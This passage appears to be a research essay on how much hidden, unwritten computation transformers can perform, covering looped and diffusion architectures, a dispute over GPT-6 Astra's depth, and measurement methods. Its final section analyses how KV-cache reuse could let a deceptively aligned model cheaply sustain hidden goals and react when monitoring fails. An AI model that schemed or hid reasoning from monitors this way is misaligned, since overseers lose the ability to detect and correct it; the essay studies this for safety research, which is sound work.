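where $h_{t-1}$ is the top layer's output at the previous position and $e_t$ is the vector for the token just written. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the token acts as a gate on the hidden state. Even layer 1 of the new column can now use results from the top of the old one.

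Wang and colleagues point out that this adds no asymptotic depth during generation, since a model that writes $T$ tokens already runs a chain of order $TL$ through them. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify the design as one that greatly increases depth. Both are right. Wang and colleagues count the full chain, which is as long as before, while Sheffield and colleagues count computation that doesn't pass through readable tokens, which can now continue along a second path beside them.

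Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Exact training would process the text one token at a time, so they approximated it with two or three parallel passes, where each pass after the first receives the previous pass's hidden states, shifted one position to the right. After instruction tuning, one of their 400-billion-token models solved 71.0% of a set of school maths problems with feedback and 67.9% with feedback switched off. A standard model trained on the same amount of text solved 68.4%. On harder competition problems, the same 400-billion-token model did slightly worse with feedback than without (45.4% against 46.0%).

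These models seem to use little of the depth that the design allows. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the KV cache for four generated solutions, averaging 420 tokens, with three parallel passes instead of one sequential step per token. Three passes can contain a hidden chain of at most three trips up the stack. The rebuilt keys and values were off by only about 1%, and they gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions, so the predictions hardly depended on longer chains. However, the models were small, and their training reached back only two feedback steps. A model with a longer training horizon might learn to use much more of the available depth.

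### Loops and shared cache slots

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. The best-known example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two layers at the bottom, a block of four that it repeats $r$ times, and two at the top, for an effective depth of $2+4r+2$ layers, or 132 when $r=32$. On school maths problems with worked examples in the prompt, Huginn scored zero with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answer's format.

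Looping multiplies the depth per token by the number of loops, but it doesn't by itself make depth grow with the length of the text. If each loop has its own cache, loop 3 at one token reads only what loop 3 computed at earlier tokens, so the unrolled network is a deeper standard transformer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the memory for separate caches grows in proportion to the number of loops. With 32 loops, Huginn's four repeated layers would store 128 sets of keys and values for every token, compared with four for a single pass.

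Geiping and colleagues therefore let loops share. With $k$ slots per token, loop $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$. Suppose the model runs ten loops with five slots:

1. Loops 1 to 5 fill the five slots, and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them. Loop 6 replaces loop 1, loop 7 replaces loop 2, and so on.
2. When the token is finished, its slots hold only the keys and values from loops 6 to 10.
3. At the next token, loop 1 looks in slot 1 of the earlier columns and finds what loop 6 left there.
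4. The new column builds on this result through its own loops, and its loop 6 writes to slot 1 for the token after.

A chain can thus climb five loops in one column, return to the bottom of the next, and climb again. After $T$ generated tokens, the chain can be up to $10+5(T-1)$ loops long, or 5,005 loops for 1,000 tokens, although no token gets more than ten loops. A limit on loops per token therefore does not limit the depth of a whole context, and calculating that depth also requires knowing which loops can read which cache entries.

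Huginn has two other features with the same effect. It can stop looping early once its prediction settles, which leaves gaps in the cache. Later tokens therefore read the deepest entry that each earlier token has, so the first loop at one token may read the tenth at another. The model can also start a new token from the final state of the previous one, which saves one or two loops on average.

These features worked without retraining because every loop uses the same matrices to make keys and values. On a test of conversation quality, Huginn scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.63 with the normal cache. Because the model wasn't trained with shared slots, nothing in training rewarded it for sending a long computation through them. The architecture allows this, but there is no evidence that Huginn does it.

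The extra depth appears only when columns run one after another, as they do when the model writes. When the model reads a prompt, software normally runs all the positions through loop 1 together, then through loop 2, and so on. No earlier column has reached loop 6 when loop 1 reads its entries, so the chain can't drop back down. This restriction matters for the tests of Astra below.

### Text diffusion

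A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises all of them together over many steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model adapted from Gemma 4, passes the current tokens from each step to the next, along with a vector for each position that averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens directly, but not the vectors.

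Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the model's opaque serial depth under two assumptions. If nobody can read what passes between steps, the chain runs through up to 48 steps, and the bound is 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model (21,235). If people can read it, only one step counts, and the bound is 23,571 operations, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

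To find out which figure is fairer, the researchers kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens in each position's vector and flattened the rest. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also worked. On 800 user prompts, the tokens above this threshold were mostly the final token for that position, a similar one, or one that ended up nearby. The top eight included many tokens that were hard to interpret, but late in the process the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, leaving little for the other seven.

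This is good evidence for the 1.1 figure in this model. Engels and colleagues say it may not carry over to other models, because the averaging step pushes the vectors towards real tokens, and heavy reinforcement learning could make them harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues judge depth by how developers trained the model rather than by tests like these, and count DiffusionGemma as deep. Diffusion models that pass on only tokens count as no deeper than a single step under either group's rules.

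### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that the model uses loops. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

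That statement leaves out how many loops Astra runs, how they share the cache, and whether the depth is for one token or a whole context. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the filler tests on competition maths, as saying that the loop count might be a setting that OpenAI has kept low and could easily raise. Another critic, Geoffrey Irving, asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind, and they told him that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is very low.

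LatentMathBench, an informal benchmark from the same month, tests for hidden depth directly. Each prompt is a list of small calculations on a few variables, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, in which most lines depend on earlier results. The model must give the final value of one variable without writing any reasoning. Measured by the list length at which a model gets half the problems right, Astra handled lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4.

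The benchmark's author then noticed that Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long but simple problem from statistical regularities, without doing every step. Two new versions make such guesses harder: one uses only swaps, and the other uses only addition, subtraction and bitwise operations. All the models scored lower on these, but Astra's lead was still about threefold. One reader found the jump striking, but replied that OpenAI's statements would border on lies if Astra shared cache slots across loops.

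*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this with a broader test. It used 37 benchmarks to estimate how long people take on tasks that Astra completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. That time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The figure is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the set has few long tasks. To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours.

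Astra does much more than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, but the results don't show that its chains of computation run from token to token. LatentMathBench puts all the steps in the prompt, and if OpenAI's software processes prompt tokens in parallel, shared cache slots would add no depth on this benchmark.

More depth per token might be enough to explain a jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best earlier models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Work on open models suggests that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon, although the researchers aren't confident in that number. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, and tripling them by about eighteen. Repeated layers probably help less than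 new ones, but the jump is a factor of about 5 to 13, which is roughly in that range.

Loops could also help in a way that isn't reflected in the number of layers. Biran and colleagues found that models failed some two-step questions because the intermediate name arrived too late to be looked up, and they corrected many of these failures by sending a column through some of its layers a second time. A looped model routinely reuses layers this way. That would fit Astra's sevenfold lead over GPT-4 on LatentMathBench with at most twice the depth, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation.

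In the time-horizon study, adding a count to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by 12 points. A better test for chains between tokens would have Astra write the filler itself, producing a fixed number of dots before answering a strictly sequential problem such as repeated squaring. In a looped transformer with separate caches, the length of the longest problem it can solve should level off after some number of dots, because the dots add room for computation but no depth. If that length kept rising in proportion to the dots, hidden results would have to be passing from the later loops of one column to the early loops of the next.

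## What per-token depth measures count and what they miss

OpenAI's statement about Astra concerns the longest chain of steps in the network, and the benchmarks measure how many questions the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. For a single behaviour, researchers more often report per-token depth. A low per-token depth may mean that the behaviour takes little computation, or that earlier columns did the computation, as in the family story.

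### Four ways to charge for a computation

Suppose a transformer uses 12 layers at position 20 of a long text to work out how two characters are related. Each of 500 later tokens needs that fact and fetches it with one attention step in layer 13. A layer-step is one layer doing useful work at one position. Working the fact out once and reading it 500 times takes 12 + 500 = 512 layer-steps. If each later token had to work it out again, the same text would take 500 × 12 = 6,000 layer-steps.

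There are at least four ways to charge for one of those 500 answers:

- Layers used at the answer token: 1, the layer that fetches the fact.
- Total work behind the answer: 13, of which 12 are in column 20 and one is in the answer's own column.
- Added cost of one more token: 1. If the text goes on and a 501st token needs the fact, it takes one more layer-step.
- Amortised cost: about 1.02, which is 512 divided among the 500 tokens that use the result.

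Total work is the right measure of how much computation a particular answer depends on, and amortised cost is the right measure of how much computation the model needs per answer when it keeps giving such answers. Amortised cost depends heavily on how many later tokens use the result. It is 13 layer-steps per token if one token does, 5 if three do, and 1.02 if 500 do. Column 20 runs before any of those tokens exist, so the amortised cost can't be determined at that point in the text.

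These figures count only useful layers. The hardware runs every layer in every column, so a 28-layer model fills 501 × 28 = 14,028 cells for these columns however the network gets its answers. Using 512 of those cells rather than 6,000 leaves more of them for other things.

### Copying, recomputing and building jointly

Two other cases make the four figures easier to compare. In one, every column independently computes the fact in 12 layers. In the other, the answer depends on 40 earlier columns, each of which uses 5 layers to compute a partial result, such as who met whom in one sentence of a long story. Every answer column then combines the 40 partial results in layers 6 to 8. Each case in the table has 500 answers.

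| How the network gets the answer | Layers at the answer token | Total work behind one answer | Added by one more answer | Amortised over 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it from an earlier column | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Recomputes it in every column | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Combines work from 40 columns | 3 | 203 | 3 | 3.4 |

Recomputing uses the most layers at the answer token, but combining the 40 columns takes about 17 times as much work behind one answer. Over all 500 answers, the totals are 512, 6,000 and 1,700. The methods rank differently again by their longest chain of dependent steps, which Sheffield and colleagues bound for whole architectures. Those lengths are 13, 12 and 8, so combining the columns has the shortest chain even though it takes the most work per answer.

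The first and third columns of numbers are identical because the cache already exists by the time another answer arrives. They differ for a position that prepares something for later positions. Suppose the token after position 20 is a full stop that the network could predict by layer 2. Per-token depth at position 20 is then 2, although all 12 layers did useful work there. Adding up per-token depth over all 501 positions would give 2 + 500 = 502, which misses ten of the layer-steps at position 20.

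If column 20 needed the fact for its own next token, its per-token depth would be 12 and the sum would be the correct 512. Measuring every position therefore counts breadcrumbs but misses pre-caching. Missing ten of 512 layer-steps is a small error, but those ten would be most of the total if only one later token had used the fact.

### What the usual methods pick up

Nobody can observe layer-steps directly. In these idealised cases, the usual methods of estimating depth would give:

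| Method | Copied | Recomputed | Built jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer where the answer is readable, or where the token could stop | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Layers that matter when removed at the answer token only | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Layers that matter when removed at every position | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Cells in a circuit that keeps positions separate | 13 | 12 | 203 |

The logit lens shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable, not how many layers the answer column used to compute it. A copied answer becomes readable at layer 13 and a recomputed one at layer 12, so the lens barely distinguishes them. It does set an upper limit on serial depth, because nothing readable at layer 13 can depend on a chain of more than 13 layers.

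Removing a layer only at the answer token gives the misleading figure of 1. Researchers usually remove layers at every position, which does disturb the computation at earlier positions. In the copying case, removing layer 5 everywhere would damage column 20's result and the answers that depend on it. But the experimenter can't tell which column was damaged. Removal also gives 8 for the jointly built answer whether it depends on 40 columns or four.

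Early stopping has a more practical problem, because a readout trained on next-token predictions would let the column with the obvious full stop exit at layer 2. Layers 3 to 12 would not run there, and 500 later tokens would lose the fact they need unless the software filled in the missing cache entries. The exit layer is therefore a fair measure of the depth that the token's own prediction needs, but it can greatly understate what the column contributes.

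Circuits do better if the researcher keeps positions separate. Many published circuits are lists of attention heads and MLPs, and a head that works at 40 positions appears on the list once. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which have a separate entry for each feature at each token. This let them trace the last word of a couplet back to "rabbit" features at the line break.

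Those graphs also leave out how attention weights are computed. In the formula for an attention head's output, $o_t=\sum_i a_{t,i}v_i$, they treat the weights $a_{t,i}$ as constants taken from the actual run, so they can show what a head carried from the line break to a later column, but not why it attended to the line break. For some behaviours, most of the computation goes into determining where to attend. In Llama-3-70B's story task, a graph with fixed attention weights would show "coffee" being carried to a later position, but would probably leave out most of the labelling and matching that led to this.

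### Do later tokens use the upper layers of earlier ones?

In a 28-layer model reading 1,000 tokens, one prediction could in principle depend on 27,001 cells, almost the whole grid. If later columns used nothing from the top half of earlier ones, the maximum would fall to 999 × 14 + 28 = 14,014 cells. That is about half as many, but still about 500 times the 28 cells in the last column.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, using four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They altered the residual streams of every token except the current one, starting at a chosen layer, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. In the milder version, they froze these streams, so all higher layers read the same vectors. In the harsher version, they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length and let the remaining layers process them as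 usual.

| Task and model | Freezing does no harm from layer | Noise does no harm from layer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, three 32-layer models | about 15 | about 20 to 25 |
| Sums of one-digit numbers, Llemma-7B | 16 | only in the top tenth |
| Questions on a passage, Llama 2 7B | 20 | about 25 |
| Questions on a passage, Yi-6B | 25 | none |
| Questions on a passage, Mistral 7B | 30 | none |

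They also replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third.

The row for sums is the most informative. Freezing the earlier columns halfway up the stack did not reduce accuracy, but adding noise to them did until almost the top, and removing the attention blocks reduced accuracy to chance. So the answer column evidently keeps reading the earlier columns through most of the stack, but what it reads was ready by the halfway point. The layer where a token reads a result is therefore a poor guide to how much computation produced that result.

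The freezing results may not generalise, since on the passage questions Mistral's answers depended on the upper layers of earlier columns almost to the end. The models are also small and old, and the tasks have short answers. The results are still encouraging for early stopping, because methods commonly fill the gap in the cache by reusing a token's last computed vector, and here that often worked without retraining.

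Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran a more precise test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They picked a position in a maths word problem, skipped one layer at every token up to that position, and looked for effects only at the tokens after it. If layer $l$ normally adds $c_l$ to the residual stream and adds $\bar c_l$ after the skip, the effect is

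$$\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the lower half at earlier positions changed what the model computed at later ones. Skipping one in the upper half had hardly any effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. But skipping layers at all positions affected the output about as much in the upper half as in the lower half. The paper concludes that the upper half refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later tokens to reuse.

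Removing one layer at a time can miss the contribution of layers that do overlapping work, because the remaining layers compensate for the missing one. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze all the upper layers together and mostly got a similar result, which makes the finding more convincing. Csordás and colleagues used ten problems for most of their measurements, so they could easily have missed rarer uses of the upper layers.

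DeepSeek V3 may be an exception when it computes at filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues found that at layer 40 of 61, later dots gave 19% to 23% of their attention to earlier dots. The logit lens decodes the two atomic numbers best around layer 50. If the token position that adds them also retrieves them at that layer, it is using states from the top fifth of the model's layers. But the atomic numbers may have been available in earlier layers in a form the lens can't decode.

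Csordás and colleagues also asked whether harder problems use more layers. They defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions. They found this surprising and took it as a sign that the model runs every problem through a circuit of fixed depth, without breaking the problem into parts and building on the results.

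That conclusion is stronger than the score supports. $e_l$ is the largest effect at any position, so it doesn't reflect how many positions are affected. If a harder problem used 40 columns at the same layers where an easy one used four, $d$ would be the same for both. It would miss the jointly built answer in the table above for the same reason. The result does show that the model didn't respond to harder questions by moving work to later layers, which is evidence about serial depth.

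Layer counts are also hard to compare between models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between every pair of layers in two models, predicting the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to do much the same computation in smaller steps, so a behaviour that takes ten layers in one model may take more in a deeper one, even if both compute it in much the same way.

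Which tokens a model is trained to predict also affects how it uses its depth. In small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths questions, later steps of a calculation did use higher layers. The effect was stronger when training left out the loss on the question's own tokens, which are mostly unpredictable. On longer multiplication and division problems, leaving out this loss raised accuracy from 36% to 63% in an architecture that shares weights between layers, and from 41% to 48% in a standard transformer. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the models no longer had to use capacity to predict the question. The myopic training experiments were meant to measure this same competition between predicting and preparing, and here it looks fairly large.

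### Accounting for a whole context

A fuller account would include how much later predictions depend on each cell in the earlier columns. The direct way to measure this is to overwrite the keys and values that one cell supplies and see how much the prediction at each later token worsens. Testing every cell takes 28,000 runs for 1,000 tokens and 28 layers. Grouping the cells into blocks of 50 positions by 4 layers reduces this to 140 runs, and a researcher could then look more closely at the blocks that matter.

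Existing experiments cover some combinations of layer and position. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz varied the layer but changed all the earlier positions together, and Csordás and colleagues did nearly the same with single layers. Brauer and colleagues varied the filler positions in their transplants but replaced the cache at all layers.

The choice of replacement affects the result. Zeros or noise can put the network in a state that did not occur in training, so the damage may come from the unusual input. An average over many texts is less disruptive. Entries from a matched problem are the most realistic and can show which answer the stored state makes more likely, but they require many matched problems.

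Even a complete map would show which cells the output depends on, but not how much computation produced them. A cell that holds the name "Gregory", straight from the input, could look as vital as one that holds the result of 12 layers of computation. To find that computation, someone would have to trace each vital cell back to the cells it relied on, and repeat this until they reached the input.

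Overwriting one column at a time can also mislead. If two columns hold the same result, overwriting either one changes nothing, so both look useless. If each holds half of the result, overwriting either one ruins the answer, so each looks responsible for all of it. Testing combinations of blocks would distinguish these cases, but 140 blocks have $2^{140}$ combinations, so researchers can only sample them.

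The cells can also be read instead of overwritten. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model, which picked out the likely intermediate values. This recovered 82% to 94% of the values across the two models and four tasks tested, with no training and no access to the right answers. When they removed the true values from the list, the language model couldn't work them out from its knowledge of the task, so the values were in the residual stream.

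The method suits these tasks because their intermediate values are numbers or names that exist as tokens, whereas a label such as "second character" may not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. The method also recovers what the columns hold without showing how many layers the model took to compute it.

Two measures discussed earlier already span token positions. Rofin and colleagues' ratio $Q(w)$ covers only the next ten tokens, and a feature computed in one layer can score as high as one that took twenty. The myopia gap covers all of a model's preparation for later tokens, but it is a single number, in units of prediction error, for one architecture on one dataset, so it can't be used to measure how much computation went into any particular answer.

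### No-chain-of-thought time horizons

Some researchers measure what a model can do in total before it writes anything, without examining its internals. A no-chain-of-thought time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. Unlike per-token depth, this measure allows for work that can happen at any position in the prompt.

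The calculation fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. With $h$ for the horizon and $s$ for the steepness, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied this to Astra, using tasks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. On the 31 benchmarks with single-token answers, $s$ was 0.276, which makes the curve very flat. The chance of success is 50% on a task as long as the horizon, 45% on one twice as long, and 35% on one ten times as long. An error of five percentage points in accuracy near the 50% point therefore moves the horizon by a factor of two.

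That is why Astra's figure depends so much on the ten imaginary long benchmarks that the researchers counted as failures. When they varied the number and length of these benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 13 minutes with twenty to 1.6 hours with one. When they instead dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out, the estimate was 9 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, and that the data supported only a horizon above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would be surprising if it never failed on long ones.

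They are right about the puzzles, which also show that a single horizon is not very informative. Among the 16 benchmarks that had a usable horizon of their own, it was 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, 24 minutes for competition maths, and 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from a record of an AI agent's actions. The median was about 4 minutes, but this excludes the benchmarks where Astra did best.

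The time that people take is also a poor guide to how many steps a network needs. In September 2026, Subramani made up 24 questions that chain several facts together and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, telling them to answer with the very first token. One group involved a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the capital:

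| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer the hardest of these questions in under two minutes. Astra usually fails it, yet solves half of the competition maths problems that take people 24 minutes. On a task that requires only repeated lookups, Astra made no errors even with ten steps in a row. A step that requires recalling a rare fact seems to be much harder for the network than one that doesn't, and the time a person needs doesn't reflect this difference.

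The score also depends on the length of the prompt. Astra gained 2 points on competition maths when the prompt included a count to ten, 6.5 with a count to 50, 9.5 with 100 and 12 with 500. Counting to 1,000 added nothing more. The weights were the same throughout, so the horizon describes a model together with the number of columns the prompt supplies. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

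Finally, a model can improve without doing more computation per answer. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining leaves them with lower perplexity (less uncertainty about the next token). Some architecture changes also help. Better features or more memorised facts would lengthen the horizon even if the number of useful layer-steps didn't change. A longer horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do more without a chain of thought, but weak evidence about how much computation it uses.

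### Dividing a shared cost among its users

Even if someone measured every layer-step in a text, no experiment could decide how to assign them to particular answers. Suppose two later tokens each use one layer-step to read the fact that took 12 layer-steps to compute in column 20. Removing just one of these tokens saves one layer-step, so this standard assigns 1 to each answer and leaves the other 12 unassigned. Assigning each answer everything it relies on gives 13 apiece, or 26 in total, although the network used only 14.

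The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared total, avoids both errors. It averages the computation that each reader adds over every order in which the readers could arrive. Whichever reader arrives first adds 13 and the other adds 1, so each is assigned 7, and the two shares add up to 14.

The rule is less obvious when the source column uses part of the work itself. Suppose column 20 needs layers 1 and 2 to predict its own next token, and only one later token reads the finished fact. The Shapley value assigns 12 layer-steps to the later token and 1 to column 20's own prediction. One could equally well assign the later token 11, because column 20 would have run the first two layers anyway, or all 13, because the later token's answer depends on them.

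Transformers compute some results that no later token uses. In the sine task of Wu and colleagues, when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, nine in ten of the sines that the model stored were never needed at later positions. The computation counted for each useful sine should include the unused ones, which makes it about ten times as high. Circuit sharing adds to this waste by producing features that no later token looks up.

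In ordinary text, which later positions use a result depends on how the text continues. If a story ends after column 20, no later position uses the fact about the two characters, but if it runs for another chapter, later positions may use that fact hundreds of times. Amortising the computation behind the fact would require averaging over possible continuations, weighted by their probability, and the answer would change with the kind of text the model reads.

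## Reuse and the argument that training favours cheap cognition

How a network spreads the computation behind a stored result across tokens matters for an argument about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because that lets it keep its own goals and pursue them later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, expects ordinary training to produce such models by default, and says speed is the only respect in which they do worse than honest ones.

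### The premises

Hubinger compares three models that all behave perfectly in training and understand what their developers want. An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and reasons that it will get more coins later if it does what training rewards now. Since behaviour alone can't distinguish the three, which one training produces depends on what else training favours.

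The speed argument against the third model has three premises:

1. Among models that perform equally well, training favours the ones that use less computation.
2. A model with hidden goals has to do reasoning that an honest model doesn't. It must work out that it should play along, what training rewards, and whether the moment has come to stop playing along.
3. The model pays for this reasoning at every token.

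If all three hold, training leans against models with hidden goals.

The extra cost is in the activations, not the weights. An honest model has to store a description of the goal that training rewards, which may be complicated. The deceptive model can work that goal out from its understanding of the world, so it needs less space in the weights but more computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) sets out this trade for three simplified programs:

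| Program | What the weights must describe | What the program must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close stand-in for the goal that training rewards | How to achieve it |
| Simple deceiver | The simplest possible goal | That it should play along, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |
| Fast deceiver | Both goals, and a test for being outside training | The result of the test, and how to achieve the current goal |

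The fast deceiver needs more space and more time than the honest program, so a training process that prefers small, fast programs would never pick it. The simple deceiver is harder to rule out because it saves space. Whether it wins depends on whether storing a fact costs more than working it out again. Suppose the training goal takes $c$ bits to store and $t$ steps to work out, and the training process treats one step of computation as being as bad as $\alpha$ extra bits. The honest program then wins if

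$$\alpha\,t>c$$

The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than searching for it, since searching involves considering several wrong candidates. It describes this intuition as vague and asks for other people's views.

### Whether training favours less computation

The first premise is shaky for a standard transformer, which runs every layer at every position whatever the weights contain. Hubinger describes speed in machine learning as mostly a hard cap set by the size of the model. *Deception I ain't got time for that* explains why a cap is a weak defence against scheming. It distinguishes a max speed prior, which favours a low cap, from an average-case speed prior, which favours low computation averaged over all inputs. A program that schemes only on easy inputs, where it has computation to spare, stays under the cap, so only the average-case prior would penalise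 it.

An average-case prior needs a network whose amount of computation varies with the input. The post suggests two ways to get one: penalising late outputs in a network that can exit early, and letting a network run repeatedly on its own output while penalising the number of runs. Hubinger adds that written reasoning may have a similar effect if training rewards the shortest chain of thought that works, although he doesn't think reading the chain would reveal a deceptive model.

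Without such a mechanism, the penalty has to come from lost capacity. Layers that work on hidden goals can't work on the task, so performance falls a little. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* quotes an estimate that if deciding to play along takes ten steps in a network that can run at most about 10,000 steps in a row, it uses around 0.1% of the available computation.

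Giving up 0.1% of a model's capacity would have a tiny effect on the loss. When Monea and colleagues went from 379 to 831 million parameters, the loss fell by 0.11. At the same rate, the 0.1% reduction would raise the loss by about 0.00014 per token, probably less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. A small, consistent pressure can still add up over a long run, but only if training optimises hard enough to respond to it. The post that quotes the estimate includes a guess that speed penalties don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, because training leaves enough slack.

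Developers could strengthen the pressure deliberately, but Hubinger thinks this would make their models uncompetitive. He points to experiments on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest model that fitted the training data did worst on new data. He thinks this happened because real data follow simple patterns, whereas the fastest program that fits them is often something like a lookup table. The Speed + Simplicity post replies that some preference for speed is natural, since a developer with a fixed budget can train on more examples if each one takes less computation. I can't settle this from the two posts alone, and a mild preference may not be enough.

 

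### One derivation, many readers

The third premise says that the model pays for its hidden reasoning at every token. The Speed + Simplicity post sets up a choice between storing a fact in the weights and working it out again, but the KV cache gives a transformer another option. One column can work out the conclusion, and every later column in the same context can read it. If $N$ tokens share the result and each spends $r$ steps reading it, the honest program wins only if

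$$\alpha\left(\frac{t}{N}+r\right)>c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal takes 50 bits to store or ten steps to work out, and that each step is penalised as much as ten bits. A deceiver that works out the goal at every token has a penalty equivalent to 100 bits, so training favours the honest program, which stores the goal for a penalty of 50. If the deceiver instead works it out once per 1,000 tokens and spends one step per token reading the result, its penalty falls to 10.1 bits and training favours the deceiver. An honest model reuses results too, but that doesn't restore the penalty on deception, because both models save on the work they have in common and the deceiver's extra reasoning still falls from ten steps per token to about one.

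The post already addresses a version of this objection. It says that if a model has memory that lasts from one training episode to the next, the computation behind a thought is spread over all the episodes, and there may be no effective speed prior left. It recommends avoiding such memory. *Deception I ain't got time for that* also lists memory as something that weakens speed priors. Both posts discuss memory between tasks, but the KV cache has the same effect within one task. The cache is emptied when the task ends, so the computation can be spread over one context at most. The ten steps add 0.05 per token in a chat of 200 tokens and 0.0001 in an agent's session of 100,000 tokens. Reading the result takes one step per token in both cases, which is nearly all of the total.

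How much reuse helps also depends on what training penalises. In the example, reuse cuts a penalty on total work by nearly a factor of ten. It cuts a penalty on the layers used at the output token by the same factor, because that token needs only one layer to read the result. It doesn't reduce a penalty on serial depth, because the ten steps must still finish before an eleventh can read their result.

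*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that "fastest" has no meaning until someone fixes a model of computation. For example, one problem takes about $N\log N$ steps on a Turing machine with one tape but about $N$ steps on a machine with two, which is roughly 20 times fewer for an input of a million symbols. The review conjectures that the fastest program for a task isn't deceptive, whichever reasonable measure of speed one uses. The amortisation example is a reason to doubt that this holds for every such measure, because the ranking of the two programs changes with the measure.

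A reader of that review pointed to research suggesting that ordinary training already favours computations with few serial steps. If so, the speed argument would withstand reuse best as an argument about depth. But *Deception I ain't got time for that* warns that a process that limits serial computation may miss deceptive work done in parallel, and a long context leaves a lot of room for parallel work.

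### What limits the saving

A column that stores a conclusion such as "behave well for now" in its residual stream has slightly less room for everything else, and a head that attends to this column attends less to others. This competition looks mild, since removing it improved the loss by only about 0.02 both in GPT-2 and in the models of Monea and colleagues. A single conclusion would also need far less room than all the preparation in those experiments. This reply shows that $r$ is above zero, but not that it is large.

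A better reply is that conclusions go out of date. "Play along during training" might hold for a whole context, but "nobody is checking this" can become false with the next message. Suppose an agent has worked for 40,000 tokens when a tool returns a log showing that monitoring has failed. The causal mask keeps the old conclusion unchanged in the cache, so positions after the log have to compute a new one, and later heads have to use it instead of the old one.

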